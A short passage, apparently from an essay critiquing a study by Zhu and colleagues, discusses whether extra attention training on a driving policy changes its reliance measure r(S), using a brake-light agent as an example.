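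The reported results compare attention and success before and after the added training, but not $r(S)$. Measuring $r(S)$ again on the trained policy would show whether reliance had shifted along with attention. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also inherits the original policy's mistakes. With the brake-light agent, $r(S)$ would be high over the light, so the training would direct more attention to it.
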